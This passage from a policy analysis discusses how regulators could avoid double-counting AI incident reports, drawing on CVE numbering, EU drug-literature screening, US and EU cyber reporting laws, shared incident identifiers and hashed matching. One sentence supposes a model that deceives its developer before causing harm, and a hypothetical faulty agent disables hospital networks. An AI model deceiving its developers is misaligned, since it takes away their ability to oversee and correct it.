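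Grouping reports doesn't make a voluntary system suitable for measuring trends. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* shows that, between 2001 and 2011, the reports air traffic controllers sent directly to NASA peaked at 1,689 in 2006. A separate programme for controllers then began to supply reports, and it contributed 8,474 in 2010. The number of reports rose about fivefold because controllers had a new way to report, so the rise is weak evidence of whether flying became more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says its reports can't show a stable trend.

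### Numbers for software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software companies, can assign these numbers. They often do so before they publish a flaw, so that security advisories, news articles and scanning tools can all cite the same number. If two organisations number the same flaw, the programme keeps one number and marks the other as rejected, with a note giving the number to use, so old references still lead to the right entry.

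A CVE number identifies a software flaw, not an attack, and criminals can use one flaw in thousands of break-ins. If AI incidents had only this kind of number, two hospitals harmed by the same faulty agent would share it, and analysts who counted the numbers would find one incident instead of two. An AI register could give the flaw one number and each incident its own, so that analysts could count each case of harm and still see the common cause.

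Similarly, Kumar and colleagues give each record in their registry of AI agent failures a permanent number that they never reassign. A record can also have a CVE number, but this is optional. Following CVE's example, they keep an event's classification out of its number, so an editor can change the recorded type of harm without breaking links to the record.

### Central screening of medical literature

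A medical journal article about a side effect can lead every company that sells the drug to file a report. Since 2015, the European Medicines Agency has screened journals for several hundred widely used substances and entered the cases it finds into the EU's database itself. Companies don't have to report those cases there, but they must still monitor the journals the Agency doesn't cover.

Journal articles were a sensible place to start, since vigiMatch flagged reports from journals as suspected duplicates far more often than other reports. But central screening reduces duplicates only in the database that receives its reports. A regulator outside the EU may still require each company to report the same article, so duplicate reports can still end up in the World Health Organization's database.

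AI regulators could use the same approach for news. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to look for incidents in the media, so an article that names four developers could prompt four reports. One office could instead read the press and give each incident a number. Developers could then cite that number, or skip the report if they had nothing to add. The office would still need good editors or matching software. The OECD's monitor also collects news centrally, but it split the Hugging Face breach into several entries.

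### Laws that let one report serve several authorities

#### The US cyber reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require many companies in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes an exception for companies that must already report to another federal agency. The exception applies only if the other report contains substantially similar information and has a substantially similar deadline, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it.

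The exception may be of little use. CISA's proposed rule, published in 2024, didn't name any existing requirement that would qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but didn't commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. The White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was more encouraging in September, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

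The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

The exception covers only reports to another federal agency, so it doesn't apply to the current reports on frontier AI, which go to California, New York, Illinois or the EU's AI Office. CIRCIA could even add another record of the same incident. In the invented example where an AI agent disables a hospital network, the hospital might have to report the outage to CISA while the developer reports the agent to the AI offices.

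#### The EU's single entry point

The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, would create a single entry point for reports of cyber incidents and data breaches. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* sums up the idea as "report once, share many". A company could meet reporting requirements under several laws by sending one notification to a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

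Conventus Law lists the laws the portal would cover, including those on network security, personal data and the digital resilience of financial firms. The AI Act is not on the list, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to add it. For now, if an AI agent steals personal data, the data breach report would go through the portal and the AI Act report would go elsewhere.

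The portal is also some way off. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the law has not yet been adopted. ENISA would have 18 months to build the portal after the law enters into force. Even if the law entered into force in January 2027, the deadline would be July 2028.

A single filing portal saves companies from filling in several forms, but it doesn't by itself prevent double counting. According to slides from the Council of the EU, national authorities should still be able to assign their own case numbers. If one notification goes to three authorities and each gives it a new number, the merged database will contain three records of the same incident. To prevent this, every copy would have to keep the portal's own number. Follow-up reports should create fewer duplicates, since companies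 could retrieve an earlier notification and add to it.

### An identifier for AI incidents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a reporting template for AI incidents. The body that receives the initial report would issue an identifier, and follow-up reports would cite it. This would prevent a clerk from mistakenly opening a new case for a letter that corrects the number of injured patients.

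It would not link reports to different authorities, so the hospital incident could get five numbers, one from each office. The developer could quote the earlier numbers in its later filings. The drug report format has a field for this, but companies and regulators often leave it blank.

The developer could instead create one number before its first filing and put it on every report. It then wouldn't have to wait for an authority to reply, which matters when the first report is due within two days. The next table applies this to all the documents in the hospital example, including the nurse's report, the two copies that authorities forward to other offices, and two newspaper articles that appear months apart.

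| Documents | Number | Records without the identifier | Records with the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filings | 12 | 4 to 12 | 1 |
| Forwarded copies | 2 | 2 | 0 (they join the developer's record) |
| Nurse's report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newspaper articles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 9 to 17 | 4 |

The identifier reduces the incident's seventeen documents to four records. This makes the rest of the matching much easier, because there are only six pairs to compare instead of 136.

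#### Reports without the number

The nurse and the journalists don't know the developer's number, so their accounts still need ordinary matching. The developer could give the number to the hospital to put on any report it files. The developer could also include the number in a public statement, so that editors of news-based databases could record it. Developers might resist sharing the number because it would reveal that they had filed a report.

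The approach also requires the developer to know that its model was involved. When Hugging Face first disclosed the July breach, it didn't name the developer of the AI system, so it had nobody to ask for a number.

#### Events that developers divide differently

If one faulty agent disables two hospitals, the developer may send one series of reports to the EU and two to California. If the developer puts the same number on all the reports, a program that matches reports by number will merge the two incidents into one. If the developer uses a different number for each hospital, the EU form must have space for both.

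If agents from two companies together cause an outage, each company will create its own number for the same incident. In 2023, NHTSA added a field for listing other companies that have reported the crash or should be expected to. An AI incident form could include a similar field for the other developer's name and, if known, that developer's incident number.

Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures of one system count as one incident or many. Until regulators settle this, each developer will have to decide, and a company that files fifty failures under one incident number will appear to have a better safety record than one that files them separately. The receiving office should be able to split or merge incident numbers, and it should keep the old numbers on file with a pointer to the new ones, as the CVE programme does.

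As with drug case numbers, someone still has to check whether reports that share a number describe the same victims and places.

### Whether to require separate filings

A shared incident number would stop separate filings from inflating the count, but companies would still have to write each one. DIGITALEUROPE argues that inconsistent deadlines "force companies to file premature updates rather than fix incidents". It wants one template and a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company confirms an incident. Different deadlines and optional amendments can also leave two states with conflicting accounts of the same failure.

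The main argument for separate filings is that each authority can enforce its own law. California can demand answers about a report the developer owed it, and can seek a penalty if the developer filed late. If the state relied on a copy from the EU's AI Office, it would depend on how quickly the office forwarded the report and on whether EU law covered the event. A single filing point that used the EU's definition would probably miss cases where a model deceives its developer but has not yet caused harm.

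Separate filings also give more than one office the chance to notice a problem. An official in New York may ask a question that nobody in California thought of. The benefit is smaller if the two offices receive identical text, since the same employees at the developer wrote both and any mistake will appear in each. Reports from different people are more valuable because they can contain different information. For example, a developer has the agent's logs, while a hospital knows which patients were hurt and when the network failed.

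NHTSA's 2025 amendment largely follows this reasoning, because it drops repeat reports but keeps those that contain different information. But companies decide for themselves whether their information differs, so if an operator and a manufacturer want to avoid attention, the regulator may never see the second account.

For frontier AI, a reasonable compromise would be a common form that the developer fills in once and sends to every authority, which would remove much of the repeated work. Each authority would keep its own power to ask questions and impose penalties, so no government would depend on another's decision to act. Hospitals, employees and the public would still report separately.

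### Comparing confidential reports

Authorities could count shared incidents without showing each other their full reports. This may be necessary between the states and the EU because EU confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office. New York's office needs this less because it can already send reports to other governmental bodies.

#### Coded tokens

One method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters called a token. The same text always gives the same token, and there is no practical way to reverse the calculation. Each office could turn the developer's name and the incident date into a single token and share only the tokens. If two offices have the same token, they probably have reports of the same incident.

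Simple tokens are easy to break when there are few possible inputs. With ten developers and 365 dates, there are only 3,650 combinations, so anyone could calculate the token for every combination and look up which developer and date each one stands for. The offices can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and sending the tokens to an intermediary that doesn't have the key, so that it can see which tokens match but not which developers or dates they stand for.

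Coded matching works poorly when entries differ slightly. "OpenAI" and "Open AI" produce completely different tokens, as do 1 March and 4 March. The intermediary can't tell that two tokens came from nearly identical text, so it can't give similar dates partial credit as the hit-miss model does. Sidhu and colleagues point out that even a seemingly simple field such as an incident's "end date" could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two careful officials could therefore enter different dates for the same incident.

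The offices can allow for some of these differences in advance. They can take developers' names from an agreed list, such as the registers that New York and Illinois will publish. For dates, one office can create a token for its recorded date, and the other can create seven, for its own recorded date and the three days on either side. A report dated 1 March would then match one dated 4 March but not one dated 10 March.

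In the earlier example of two states with 20 filings each, about 13 of the 15 true pairs named the same developer and were dated within three days of each other. So did one or two of the other 385 pairs. The seven-token method would find the same pairs, and the offices could then discuss them individually. Allowing a wider range of dates would find more true pairs but also more false ones.

Written descriptions are much harder to compare this way, because two people almost never describe an incident in exactly the same words. The method therefore loses the descriptions, which would often show whether two reports cover the same incident. Some codes preserve some of the similarity between names or texts, but they also reveal more about what the reports contain.

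#### A trusted intermediary

Another option is to let one trusted body read the reports from every office. It could compare the full descriptions, call the developer if necessary, and return only a list of matching cases or the number of distinct incidents. NHTSA does something similar for crash data. It receives each car's full identification number but publishes only the first 11 characters, with codes that show outsiders when two reports concern the same car or the same crash.

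An intermediary for AI incidents would need legal permission from every government involved, and its files would be an attractive target for hackers. It would also need rules for handling incidents that a developer had reported to one authority and hidden from another. Telling the second authority would reveal a confidential report, but staying silent would help the developer break the law.

If developers put the same number on every filing about an incident, the offices could do most of the comparison themselves. They would only have to exchange lists of numbers, which would match even if the dates or descriptions differed. The numbers should be random, since one that contained the company's name or a date would reveal part of the report. A person would still have to read reports from the public.
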